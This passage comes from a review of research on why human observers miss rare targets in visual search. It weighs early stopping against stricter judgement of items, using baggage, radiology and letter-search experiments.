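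| | Control block | Block with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Search errors, as a share of target trials | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Identification errors, as a share of target trials | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| Items inspected before a correct "absent" | 16.5 | 16.8 |

Search errors fell by almost a third, although the students inspected almost the same number of items. They had changed where they looked first. During roughly their first dozen fixations on displays without a target, they favoured distractors that resembled the target that appeared in most of the probes. Search errors fell significantly for that target but not for the other, although the two improvements did not differ significantly. The small fall in identification errors was not significant either.

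Search errors can therefore rise even if the quitting threshold does not fall. When targets become rare, observers may also direct their eyes less effectively towards likely targets, and so fail to look at some of them in a search of the same length. To show that people are stopping earlier, researchers also need to count the items they inspect on target-free trials. Peltier and Becker found that observers inspected fewer items on these trials when targets were rare.

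The number of uninspected items is also a poor guide to the number of search errors. In the control block, the students left about 31% of the items uninspected when there was no target. If they had inspected items in random order and could find a target only by looking directly at it, they would have failed to reach about 31% of the targets. But they made search errors on only 18% of target trials, probably because they looked at promising items first and noticed some targets out of the corner of the eye.

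### More searching after a find

In three experiments, Hollands compared 200 trials at 50% prevalence with 1,000 trials at 2% or 0%. In the second and third, he also adjusted the difficulty of the task. People made more searching eye movements at 50% prevalence. Hollands traced the difference to the first target-free trial after a find, when people searched more.

Such a boost would lengthen the average search much more at 50% prevalence than at 2%. If people find every target, half of the target-free trials at 50% prevalence come right after a find, compared with one in 50 at 2%. People could therefore respond to each find the same way at both prevalences and still search less, on average, when targets are rare.

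Hollands interprets this as reinforcement, in which each find rewards the eye movements that led to it. Unlike Chun and Wolfe's rule, this explanation does not require people to know about their misses, so it could also apply outside the laboratory. But a find may make people expect another target soon, which would lengthen the next search without reinforcement.

The third experiment's low-prevalence condition had no targets, so it can show how rarity changes searching but not how many misses that change causes.

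Hollands also found that people tended to start searching where the items were most densely packed. He suggests that people treat a dense area as a sign that a target is likely to be there. But looking at a dense area early does not guarantee finding a target there. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment, people missed 31% of the targets in tight clusters of letters and 22% of those standing alone.

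### Whether people miss the same targets twice

Wolfe and colleagues propose that people miss more targets in clusters because their eyes move on before they have processed every letter nearby. People can process a letter about every 50 milliseconds, which allows five or six letters per fixation. If more letters than that lie within the functional visual field, chance may determine which ones they leave out.

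Wolfe and colleagues tested whether misses are random by showing each display twice, at unpredictable points among 400 trials. If a miss depends entirely on the display, someone who misses a target once should miss it again. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the product of the miss rates for the two showings.

In the second experiment, 21 people searched for a T that closely resembled the Ls around it. In displays of 18 letters, they missed 41% of the targets on the first showing and 36% on the second. If the misses were random, people would miss 15% of the targets both times, and if the misses depended entirely on the display, they would miss 36% both times. They missed 20% both times, which is much closer to the random prediction. From each person's results, Wolfe and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the misses were random in these displays and about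 90% in displays of 36 letters. In the first experiment, the estimates were 80% for isolated targets and 70% for targets in clusters.

Most of these misses were not motor errors. People had a second after each answer to reverse it, and Wolfe and colleagues excluded trials with reversed answers, about 1% of the total in the second experiment.

The result contrasts with the baggage experiments of 2007, in which pairs of observers tended to miss the same weapons. The targets probably account for much of the difference. A T is easy to recognize once someone has found it, whereas some X-rayed weapons look much less like weapons than others. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract from 2026, supports this explanation. Twenty-two people searched displays that could contain two Ts, and each display was shown twice. When both Ts stood out clearly from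 the background, people made a miss both times on only 4.8% of the displays, which is consistent with chance. When one of the Ts was faint, they made a miss both times on 17.8%.

Either mechanism could produce random misses. People will miss different targets each time if they check the letters in a varying order and stop early, or if they look at every letter but apply a strict criterion to evidence that varies from one look to the next. The results count only against a version of the criterion-shift account in which certain targets always provide too little evidence, and only in searches where all the targets are equally clear. Wolfe and colleagues used 50% prevalence and did not track eye movements, so they could not test whether the additional misses at low prevalence are random too.

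### How much of the effect each mechanism explains

Peltier and Becker's figure of 76% covers all misses at 10% prevalence, including those that people would also make if targets were common. The mix of error types may differ among the additional misses that make up the low-prevalence effect. That mix is limited by the other result, that people found targets about twice as often at 50% prevalence as at 10%. The table uses three possible pairs of hit rates. Its last column assumes that nobody made identification errors at 50% prevalence, which gives the largest share of the increase in misses that those errors could account for.

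| Hit rate at 50% prevalence | Hit rate at 10% prevalence | Increase in misses | Identification errors at 10%, as a share of target trials | Largest possible share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 45 points | 13% | 29% |
| 80% | 40% | 40 points | 14% | 36% |
| 70% | 35% | 35 points | 16% | 45% |

With these hit rates, search errors account for at least 55% to 71% of the low-prevalence effect in this task. The true share is probably higher, since people also misidentify some targets when targets are common. The observers inspected fewer items, so early stopping probably causes most of these search errors, but weaker guidance may cause some.

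Counting errors this way understates the effect of the item-level criterion, because people can't misidentify a target they never look at. In the middle row, people miss 60% of the targets at 10% prevalence. They never look at 46% of the targets, and they fail to report about 26% of the rest. If they looked at every target but judged items in the same way, they would still miss about 26%, assuming the targets they skipped are no harder to identify, compared with 20% at 50% prevalence. If they reported every target they looked at but stopped just as early, they would miss 46%. In this example, preventing early stopping would therefore help much more than changing how people judge items, but it would not remove the whole effect. Early stopping is also hard to prevent, and showing people which parts of a display they have not yet looked at has not made their searches more thorough.

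The division applies to crowded displays of small items in which all targets are rare and people decide when to stop searching. The balance was more even in the control block of the probe experiment, which had two targets at 10% each, and search errors made up 56% of the misses. Those students inspected about two-thirds of each target-free display. In Peltier and Becker's 2017 guessing experiment, which also used 24 letters, people inspected fewer than a third at 10% prevalence. The less of a display people inspect, the more targets they can miss without looking at them. When one target is rare but targets overall are common, as in Godwin and colleagues' experiments, changes in how people judge items explain most of the effect.

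The kind of memory people rely on may also matter. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, compared searches for objects people had memorised beforehand with searches for objects they had just seen. People missed a larger share of targets at 10% prevalence than at 90%, and miss rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of search. But the trial-level criterion was related to target-absent response time only for the memorised objects. Similar miss rates may therefore come from different combinations of early stopping and stricter judgement.

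Eye-tracking studies of radiologists suggest that more than a third of missed cancers are search errors, probably a smaller share than the 76% in Peltier and Becker's search task. A faint lesion can resemble healthy tissue even when a radiologist looks straight at it. But the radiology figure covers all missed cancers, including those a radiologist would miss at any prevalence. To learn how much of the low-prevalence effect in radiology comes from stopping early, researchers would have to track radiologists' eyes on the same cases when cancer is common and when it is rare.

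## Does the effect survive when observers cannot stop early?

If people missed rare targets only because they gave up too soon, the low-prevalence effect should disappear when they cannot end a search. Researchers have prevented people from stopping early by showing items in a fixed-pace stream, replacing each display automatically after a few seconds, using moving displays that run without a break, or removing the "absent" key.

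The effect has survived in almost all of these experiments, so early stopping cannot be its only cause. It is harder to tell how much of the effect early stopping produces, because observers who cannot end a display can still stop looking at it, and some of the designs also changed something else.

### Displays that move on by themselves

The oldest evidence comes from vigilance research, where "signal probability" means the share of events that contain a target. In Colquhoun and Baddeley's disk experiments, published in 1964 and 1969, observers had no key for "absent", and each array of disks appeared for a fixed time that they could not change. According to Becker and colleagues, observers still missed a larger share of the targets when fewer arrays contained one.

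False alarms also fell in the 1969 experiment, which suggests a stricter criterion. Chan and Chan report that Colquhoun attributed the effect of signal probability to a decision bias. Becker and colleagues suggest that observers may have stopped searching each array early and waited for the next one. But the 1969 arrays held only six disks and changed every two seconds, so observers had little searching to skip.

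Hout, Walenchok and colleagues applied the same logic to visual search in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*. They compared ordinary search, with eye tracking, to two kinds of rapid stream. In a stream, items appear one after another at a pace the computer sets, so observers can neither shorten the search nor choose which item to inspect next. Observers looked for a common target and a rare one in the same session, and even in the streams they missed the rare target more often than the common one. Peltier and Becker's stream experiment also produced the effect.

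Streams are the cleanest of these tests because they leave observers with so few choices. If people miss more rare targets in a stream, rarity must affect how they process each item. They may demand more evidence, or they may run out of time. Eye-tracking studies have found that people take longer to recognise rare targets, and in a stream the next item may replace the target before they have finished.

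### Searches that never end

Chan and Chan built a laboratory version of a lifeguard's task, in which observers watch a scene continuously instead of approving or rejecting separate displays. Students watched 35 disks whose colours kept changing and pressed the space bar when they saw one turn green. Each target stayed green for two seconds. One 15-minute session had 60 targets and the other had 10.

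The students' miss rate was 7.2 percentage points higher when targets were rare, and they responded more slowly to the targets they found. In three more experiments, in which students looked for green or vertical bars, the difference ranged from 7.6 to 12.1 points. The students never gave an "absent" answer, so they could not have given one too early or out of habit.

False alarms usually fall when targets are rare, as they should if observers adopt a stricter item-level criterion, but the number the students made hardly changed. Chan and Chan suggest that the raw count is misleading, because a session with fewer targets leaves more time in which a key press counts as a false alarm. Each target counted as present for about 2.9 seconds, so 60 targets left about 726 of the 900 seconds free of targets, and 10 left about 871. The same number of false alarms therefore implies a rate about 17%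 lower when targets were rare. This explains only a small part of the discrepancy, since the false-alarm rate in Goodhew and Edwards's online gun search fell by more than two-thirds.

A better explanation, which Chan and Chan also offer, is that a continuous display never requires an answer, so people have no reason to guess "present" after finding nothing. Such guesses produced most of the false alarms in Schwark and colleagues' first experiment. However, Chan and Chan's students averaged only one to six false alarms per session, so a modest change in their criterion could also have gone undetected.

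Chan and Chan then asked whether rarity makes targets harder to find or harder to identify once found. They compared displays of 4 and 12 items. If attention is slower to reach rare targets, adding items should delay their detection more than that of common ones. Adding items had this effect when students looked for a common and a rare kind of target at once, but not when they looked for a single kind that was common in some sessions and rare in others. They still missed more targets of the single kind when it was rare. Chan and Chan conclude that rarity mainly affects identification when people look for a single kind of target, and that a common target also draws attention away from a rare one when people look for both.

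In one experiment, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues had people watch 108 colour-changing squares for 40 seconds at a time and found that prevalence did not affect the miss rate. They suggested that targets were effectively rare in both conditions because squares showed the target colour so little of the time. Chan and Chan point instead to distractors that came very close to the target colour. The false-alarm rate was about 60% at low prevalence and about 20% at high prevalence, perhaps because people who saw more targets learned to tell them from these distractors.

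### Moving letters

Becker and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2024, using the same letters in still and moving displays. They expected the effect to be much smaller in the moving displays because these had no separate trials for observers to end early, and earlier eye tracking had shown that observers never looked at about three-quarters of the targets they missed at 10% prevalence.

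Participants looked for a T or an L among 23 or 24 similar shapes. In the moving version, a new item entered the screen every quarter of a second, drifted across it for six seconds and left, so 24 items were always in view. The display ran for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. In the still version, they saw 240 separate displays and had keys for both "present" and "absent". For the analysis, Becker and colleagues divided the moving display into 240 six-second periods, of which 10% or 40% contained a target. Each of the 193 people in the first experiment saw one version at one prevalence.

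Across both versions, people found 48.4% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. The effect did not differ reliably between still and moving displays. In the second experiment, 115 people searched for both kinds of target in the same session. One kind appeared on 40% of displays and the other on 10%, so half of the displays contained a target. People still found a smaller share of the rarer targets (36.8%) than of the more common ones (41.4%). The published averages imply the following rates for each version.

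| Experiment | Display | Found at 40% | Found at 10% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of target | Still | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| One kind of target | Moving | 43% | 37% | 6 points |
| Two kinds of target | Still | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| Two kinds of target | Moving | 38% | 33% | 5 points |

The similarity of these differences is only weak evidence that the effect is equally large in moving and still displays. In the first experiment, the published standard errors are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 7 points smaller to about 10 points larger in moving displays than in still ones. Since the whole effect was only about 5 points, the experiment could not have detected a halving of the effect in moving displays. Neither the 4-point nor the 6-point difference would be statistically reliable alone.

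The still displays also differed from an ordinary search because they stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever people pressed, so a quick "absent" answer saved no time. People still answered "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner at 10% prevalence, but the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test. Peltier and Becker found a much larger effect in a search where people controlled when each display ended. The effect may have been smaller in the still displays because the fixed duration had already removed most of the benefit of stopping early. If so, early stopping may still explain much of the effect in ordinary search, and comparing still and moving displays would be a poor test of it. Other differences, such as the narrower range of prevalence and the absence of feedback, may also have reduced the effect.

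The moving displays did not ensure a thorough search either. People found most of their targets in the upper middle of the screen, whereas in still displays they found them over a much wider area. Becker and colleagues infer that people watching the moving letters kept their gaze in roughly one place and judged items as they drifted past. But they did not track eye movements, and they acknowledge that people may have looked away from the screen or stopped searching for a while. Doing this more often when targets are rare would effectively be a form of stopping early.

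### A threshold for being inspected at all

Becker and colleagues explain their results with the activation threshold from Chun and Wolfe's model, which an item's activation must exceed before observers inspect it. They argue that when targets are rare, observers set a higher threshold, so they have fewer items to inspect and quit a still display sooner. In a moving display, the same threshold would apply to the items passing through the area they are watching.

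A higher activation threshold could cause misses even if the observer sees just as much of the display and judges each inspected item as before. Suppose, for illustration, that distractor and target activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the target mean is 1 unit above the distractor mean. With the threshold at the distractor mean, the observer inspects about 12 of 23 distractors and fails to select 16% of targets. Raising the threshold by half a unit reduces the distractors inspected to about 7 and increases the unselected targets to 31%.

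| What changes when targets are rare | What happens to a missed target | Can it cause misses in a display that never ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quitting threshold | The search ends before the observer reaches it | Only if the observer stops looking |
| Stricter item-level criterion | The observer inspects it and rejects it | Yes |
| Higher activation threshold | The observer never selects it for inspection | Yes |

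An eye tracker would usually record a target below the activation threshold as a search error, the same as one the observer had no time to reach. Counting search errors therefore cannot show whether people stopped too soon or selected too few items. More time should help people who stopped too soon, but it should help those who selected too few items only if they use it to inspect items they would otherwise have ignored.

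The case for the activation threshold in moving displays is indirect. Becker and colleagues accept that rarity also changes how people judge each item, and that this change alone could produce the effect they found. They doubt that it explains the whole effect because so many misses in ordinary search are search errors. But people could end those searches themselves, so the high number of search errors may result from early stopping, which the moving displays were meant to rule out.

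The experiment with two kinds of target is also difficult for the activation-threshold account to explain. A single threshold applies to every item, so raising it should make people miss more Ts and more Ls. But people missed more of whichever letter was rarer. To explain this, the account must also assume that the rarer letter received less activation, perhaps because people kept the more common one more firmly in mind. Chan and Chan found that attention favoured the more common target when the two targets differed as clearly as a colour and an orientation. In the moving-letter task, however, both targets closely resembled the distractors, and earlier eye-tracking studies found no such preference when the two targets looked alike. A stricter item-level criterion for the rarer letter explains the result more simply.

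The streams also provide evidence against the activation threshold as a complete explanation, because observers have little to select when items appear one at a time. Another piece of evidence is that, with a single kind of target, additional items delayed detection equally whether targets were common or rare. If people had inspected fewer distractors when targets were rare, additional distractors should have delayed them less. This second finding is not decisive, because it concerns only the targets that people found.

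Another possibility, between early stopping and a stricter criterion, is that people give up early on each item, even when they cannot end the search early. Wolfe and two colleagues proposed in 2022 that people allot a limited time to each item and move on when it runs out. Becker and colleagues note that if this time becomes shorter when targets are rare, some targets will not reach awareness before it ends.

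### Taking away the "absent" key

Researchers at Kyoto University reported in 2026 that the low-prevalence effect was smaller in a go/no-go task, where people respond when they see a target and otherwise do nothing. Students looked for a T among 11 slightly distorted Ls, with a target on 50% or 5% of trials. Twenty students had the usual two keys. Another 20 had only a "present" key, and a display without a response vanished by itself. Neither group received feedback.

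In the first experiment, the go/no-go displays lasted between 2.0 and 2.9 seconds. The second experiment, with 40 new students, set the duration separately for each student. Each student first did a short block at 50% prevalence using both keys. The later displays lasted at least as long as that student's average time to answer "absent" correctly, and at most 0.9 seconds longer. The table gives the share of targets missed.

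| Experiment | Task | Missed at 50% | Missed at 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range of display times for everyone | Two keys | 9.0% | 31.5% | 22.5 points |
| Same range of display times for everyone | Go/no-go | 15.2% | 24.8% | 9.7 points |
| Individual display times | Two keys | 15.5% | 30.7% | 15.2 points |
| Individual display times | Go/no-go | 3.3% | 11.5% | 8.2 points |

The first experiment reduced the effect by more than half, but about half of that reduction came from more misses when targets were common. At 5% prevalence, the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant. The displays were probably too short for students to finish every search. Students with two keys took an average of 2.7 seconds to answer "absent" at 50% prevalence, whereas the average go/no-go display lasted less than 2.5 seconds. The go/no-go group missed 24% of targets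 in the shorter displays and 17% in the longer ones.

Individual display times solved this problem. The go/no-go group missed far fewer targets at both prevalences and made no more false alarms than the two-key group. But its low-prevalence effect was smaller only when measured in percentage points. Its miss rate was 3.5 times as high at 5% prevalence as at 50%, while the two-key group's was twice as high. On the scale that signal detection theory uses, z(H) fell by about 0.64 in the go/no-go group and 0.51 in the two-key group. The method clearly helped people find rare targets in this experiment, but it is less clear that it made them less sensitive to rarity. In the first experiment, the effect was smaller on the z(H) scale too.

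The study's strongest sign of early stopping is the change in performance during the long low-prevalence block. Between the first and second halves, students with two keys sped up their correct "absent" answers from 2.1 to 1.6 seconds, and their misses rose from 24% to 37%. The go/no-go group missed 12% and then 11%. General fatigue should have affected both groups. The pattern fits a quitting threshold that falls as "absent" answers accumulate, although Chun and Wolfe's rule would also require the students to assume, without feedback, that those answers were right.

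Observers may still decide to quit searching even without a key to press. Gomez and colleagues fitted diffusion models to go/no-go tasks in 2007 and concluded that people can reach a "no" decision before a trial ends without making a response. A student in the Kyoto experiment could likewise have decided that there was no T and waited for the display to vanish. Eye tracking would show whether students did this more often when targets were rare.

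The go/no-go group also had much more time. In the second experiment, its target-free displays lasted about 3.8 seconds on average, twice as long as students with two keys chose to spend on such displays at 5% prevalence. The low-prevalence block took 57 minutes instead of 37. Either the longer displays or the missing key could have reduced the misses, and the Kyoto researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. An experiment that could would give students both keys but keep each display on screen as long as in the go/no-go task.

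## Does making people search longer recover the missed targets?

If people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, making them search longer should help them find more. Researchers have warned people who answered too quickly, shown them which parts of a display they had skipped, and made it more tedious to answer "absent". They usually hoped to help screeners and radiologists, but these interventions also test explanations of the effect.

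A longer search cannot prevent misses in which the observer finds the target but presses the wrong key, so the value of longer searches depends partly on how common these slips are.

### Misses that observers can take back

Fleck and Mitroff tested their motor-error explanation by giving ten more observers a correction key. The search for tools was otherwise the same, but pressing "Escape" during a trial reversed the answer to the previous trial. Observers received no feedback, so they had to notice their own mistakes. About 94% of their corrections were of misses. The table gives the share of tools missed.

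| Prevalence | No correction key | With the key, first answers | With the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so having the key did not make people careless. After people corrected their answers, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect on misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers had noticed most of these tools but answered too fast.

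Response times in the group without the key supported this view. At 2% prevalence, observers answered 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. They also answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a tool than just before, so some of them seem to have known they had missed it, although nobody had told them.

However, the correction key did not clearly eliminate the effect. Observers' miss rate was still two and a half times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Each observer saw only 20 tools at 2%, so a real difference of six percentage points could easily go undetected in a group of ten. Corrections cut the increase in the miss rate by about two-thirds, from 19 points to 6, but by about 40% on the z(H) scale of signal detection theory, from 0.79 to 0.47.

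Some of the corrected misses may not have been slips of the hand either. Fleck and Mitroff allow that observers may have recognised the tool from a lingering impression of the display. Suppose an observer gives up after checking ten of twelve objects, then notices a hammer just as they press the key. They will correct the answer, but their mistake was to stop searching too soon. A correction shows that the observer soon knew about the target, but not that they knew about it when they decided to answer.

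In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let observers correct their answers in a harder search of simulated baggage, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. A hammer among fruit and toys is unmistakable once seen, so an observer who presses the wrong key will usually notice the mistake. But someone who mistook a gun for a hair dryer, or never looked at it, has no reason to change their answer.

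Slips may therefore explain a large part of the effect in quick, easy searches, but they explain much less of it in difficult ones. They are also unlikely to matter much in radiology. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, so they have little chance to fall into an automatic rhythm. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, and Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting them rewind the conveyor belt.

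### Speeding tickets

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) made the most direct attempt to slow people down. In their baggage search study, they gave observers a "speeding ticket", a warning that they had answered too quickly. According to Peltier and Becker's *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017), the tickets slowed "absent" answers but did not change accuracy, criterion or sensitivity.

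Early stopping may not have caused the misses. If observers had been overlooking weapons for lack of time, the extra time should have helped them find some. This interpretation agrees with the other baggage experiments in the 2007 paper, in which low prevalence mainly made observers' criterion more conservative.

Peltier and Becker suggest instead that observers decided there was no weapon, stopped searching and waited until they could answer without getting a ticket. In that case, the tickets lengthened the response time but not the search, and the quitting threshold stayed as low as before. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that observers may have put off starting the search or been distracted by watching their own speed. They also suggest that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

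The tickets penalised fast answers but did not reward a thorough search, so waiting was a sensible response. Slow answers can accompany poor searching in other circumstances too. In Dewis and colleagues' letter search, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent" but missed more targets.

Eye tracking could help decide between these interpretations, because observers who were searching for longer, rather than just waiting, would inspect more objects or return to some of them. If observers did this and still missed the same weapons, early stopping would be a poor explanation of those misses.

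Even then, the result might not apply to other searches. X-rayed weapons are often hard to recognise, so observers may have looked at many of the missed ones and dismissed them, and more time might not change their minds. In letter searches with rare targets, people never looked at most of the letters they miss, so a longer search could recover more. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that nearly all misses may be random when targets are clearly visible, and suggests that they will be hard to reduce without more time and attention.

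### Showing people where they have looked

Peltier and Becker tried to get people to spend the extra time searching by showing them which parts of a display they had already inspected. This method does not require knowing whether a target is present, so in principle it could work at an airport checkpoint, where nobody can immediately tell a screener that they missed a weapon.

The experimenters recruited 369 students for four experiments at 10% prevalence and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. In the first three, students looked for Waldo, a small cartoon figure, in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures. The experimenters had removed him from most of the pictures. An invisible grid divided each picture into 48 segments.

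In the first experiment, a grey layer dimmed the picture, and each segment became clear when the student looked at it. In the second, segments started clear and turned grey after the student looked away. In the third, the computer cleared one segment every 540 milliseconds, in reading order, regardless of where the student was looking. The fourth experiment tested the two eye-controlled methods with a T among Ls and one letter in each of 24 segments. Each pair of figures in the table compares students without feedback to students with it.

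| Search | Feedback | Targets found | False alarms | Time to answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo | Segments clear when looked at | 65% → 76% | 15% → 12% | 30.8 → 37.8 s |
| Waldo | Segments turn grey afterwards | 66% → 53% | 9% → 10% | 29.8 → 19.4 s |
| Waldo | Computer clears segments in order | 71% → 59% | 22% → 27% | 28.1 → 28.0 s |
| T among Ls | Segments turn grey afterwards | 35% → 32% | 2% → 3% | 5.5 → 6.4 s |
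| T among Ls | Segments clear when looked at | 35% → 37% | 2% → 6% | 5.5 → 6.9 s |

Peltier and Becker measured accuracy by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. By this measure, feedback improved performance in the first experiment, harmed it in the second and third, and made no reliable difference in the fourth. The evidence for the improvement is weak, since the data were only about two and a half times as likely if feedback had an effect as if it had none.

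The results of the first two experiments fit the idea that stopping early causes misses. In the first, students with feedback inspected more segments, took longer to give up and found Waldo more often. In the second, those with feedback gave up ten seconds sooner and found him less often. But feedback in the second experiment also made students go back much less often than the control group to segments they had already seen. Each segment contained several figures, so a student who looked at one and moved on could easily miss Waldo beside it. Peltier and Becker add that people need a longer look to recognise a rare target, so hurrying from one segment to the next could also produce more identification errors.

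The fourth experiment avoided this problem because each segment contained only one letter. When segments cleared as students looked at them, students took 25% longer to answer "absent" but were no more accurate. Like the speeding tickets, this feedback seems to have made people search longer without helping them find more targets.

But the extra time may have been too short to make a detectable difference. In Peltier and Becker's similar guessing experiment, students at 10% prevalence inspected about seven letters in 5.4 seconds before answering "absent". At that pace, an extra 1.4 seconds allows about two more letters out of 24. If students searched in random order, those two letters would raise the hit rate by about eight percentage points, a gain that the published standard errors barely rule out. The control group had missed almost two-thirds of the targets, so a remedy that made students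 search most of the display could have raised the hit rate far more.

All four experiments used only rare targets, so they can show whether feedback helps people find them, but not whether it narrows the gap between rare and common targets. Drew and Williams tested similar feedback independently and also found little benefit. Peltier and Becker had expected the method to work but now advise against trying it in practice.

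### Splitting a display into parts

People might also search more thoroughly if they had less to search at once. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided displays of letters into two sets. In one experiment, the left or right half of the display appeared before the other half. In another, the two sets were spread over the same area. Dividing the displays did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

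This makes it unlikely that people miss rare targets merely because a full display is too large to search at once. It is weaker evidence against early stopping, because people can stop early in each half. Someone who usually inspects 60% of a 20-item display might inspect six of the ten items in each half and still skip eight in total.

Showing an image in smaller pieces, one after another, may work better. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) reports that people searched more accurately when segments of an image appeared in rapid succession. One motive for the method was that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it shows no lesion. A stream shows every segment, including those the observer might not have chosen to look at. The gain in accuracy may not reduce the low-prevalence effect, however, because people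 also miss rare targets more often in streams of single items.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In the seven experiments of the 2007 paper, the only remedy that worked was short bursts of trials at 50% prevalence, which did not force anyone to search longer. After each answer in a burst, the bag stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, and a message told observers whether they had found or missed it. Outside the bursts, observers found more weapons but also raised more false alarms, and Peltier and Becker report that sensitivity did not improve.

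This pattern suggests that observers adopted a more liberal criterion, either by accepting weaker evidence that an object was a weapon or by guessing "present" more often after an unsuccessful search.

The bursts have a different effect in searches for letters. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a T among Ls at 10% prevalence. About half did a burst of 50 trials at 50% prevalence halfway through, and the rest did 50 target trials scattered among the ordinary ones. Both groups found more of the rare targets than they did without the extra trials, and neither made significantly more false alarms. They also took about 8% longer to answer "absent", which could mean they searched more thoroughly.

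A stable false-alarm rate is weak evidence that the criterion stayed the same, because false alarms were rare to begin with. Suppose an observer finds 68% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of target-free displays. A pure criterion shift that raised the hit rate to 76% would add fewer than one false alarm per 100 target-free displays, bringing the false-alarm rate to about 1.8%.

The second experiment gives better reason to doubt that longer searches recovered the targets. Students looked for both a T and an O, each at 10% prevalence. For 67 of them, the extra trials all contained the same one of these letters. Students in this experiment took about 6% longer to answer "absent" when there were extra trials, and this slowing did not differ reliably between versions. But the 67 students found more only of the letter in their extra trials, although a generally longer search should have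 helped them find more of both. They may have spent the extra time on items that resembled the letter they had seen more often. The later eye-tracking experiment supports this explanation, since its students looked at such items first and found more targets without inspecting more of the display.

In the letter experiments, frequently seeing one kind of target therefore seems to make people better at directing their eyes towards it. The false alarms in the baggage experiment suggest that bursts work by changing the item-level criterion, but the letter experiments do not show this. Real weapons vary much more than the letter T, so extra trials with a few familiar weapons may do little to help screeners find unfamiliar ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding catch trials to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

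Another remedy is to have people choose an item in every display. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a study in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people often chose it. But the task requires a choice even when there is no target, so airport screeners using it would flag an object in every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore also asked whether the chosen item was a target, and the effect returned in the answers to that question.

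Early stopping doesn't easily explain that return, because people who had chosen the target had already found it. They must have selected some targets as the most likely item in the display and then rejected them, as they would if they demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The disappearance of the effect in Taylor and colleagues' task fits both mechanisms more easily, because choosing the best match may require a longer search and also removes the need to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

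### Making "absent" the harder answer

Speeding tickets let people wait without searching, whereas making "absent" answers effortful gives them a reason to keep looking. They can avoid the effort only by finding a target or saying they have found one.

In *Increased physical effort reduces miss errors in visual search*, Moher, Boyd and colleagues (2025) had people look for a vertical line among tilted ones. In one block, people answered "absent" by reaching to the top of the display and "present" by reaching to the bottom, which took less effort. In the other block, the positions were reversed. People missed fewer targets when "absent" required the longer reach. In Durgin and colleagues' key-press experiment, which used the same kind of search, requiring three keys to answer "absent" also reduced misses and slowed "absent" answers.

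Part of that delay may be the time it takes to press two more keys, so the lower miss rate is better evidence of a longer search than the response time is. But misses could also fall because a slow or complicated response gives people time to notice a target and change their minds, which would catch some of the slips that Fleck and Mitroff's correction key revealed. People may also answer "present" more readily when in doubt. Eye tracking could show whether they inspect more of the display.

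The incentive to keep searching may also weaken as targets become rarer. Suppose someone has searched half of a display in random order, overlooked nothing, and found no target. At 50% prevalence, there is still a 33% chance that the other half contains a target, and finding it would spare the person the effort of answering "absent". At 2% prevalence, the chance is about 1%, so the person will almost certainly have to make that effort anyway. Moher and colleagues tested people at both 50% and 10% prevalence but have not yet reported whether the longer reach helps as much when targets are rare.

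## How do observers learn that targets are rare, and what does feedback change?

A suitcase looks the same whether weapons appear in half of all bags or in one in fifty. Prevalence can therefore affect a search only through the observer's expectations, which may come from recent trials, instructions or feedback. Some of these sources seem to change how long people search without clearly changing how often they miss targets.

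### How many past trials count

In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 people search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Each person completed 300 trials at each of three prevalences. Nobody told them the prevalence, but after each answer they saw a message showing whether they were right, and an outline marked any weapon. At the end of each block, they estimated how many bags had contained a weapon.

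| Prevalence | Average estimate | Time to answer "absent" | Weapons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 1,184 ms | 15% |
| 50% | 55% | 1,510 ms | 6% |
| 94% | 92% | 2,728 ms | 2% |

The estimates were very accurate. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.6 at 6% to −0.3 at 94%.

Within each block, the share of weapons in the last 5, 7, 10 or 20 trials had no reliable effect on how long people took to answer "absent". If people judged prevalence from the last few trials, their search times should have varied with this share, which changes by chance. At 50% prevalence, for example, ten trials in a row may contain three weapons or seven. In a larger dataset, in which 20 people each searched for a T among Ls 600 times, the effect was reliable but small, with each additional target in the last ten trials slowing answers by about 28 milliseconds.

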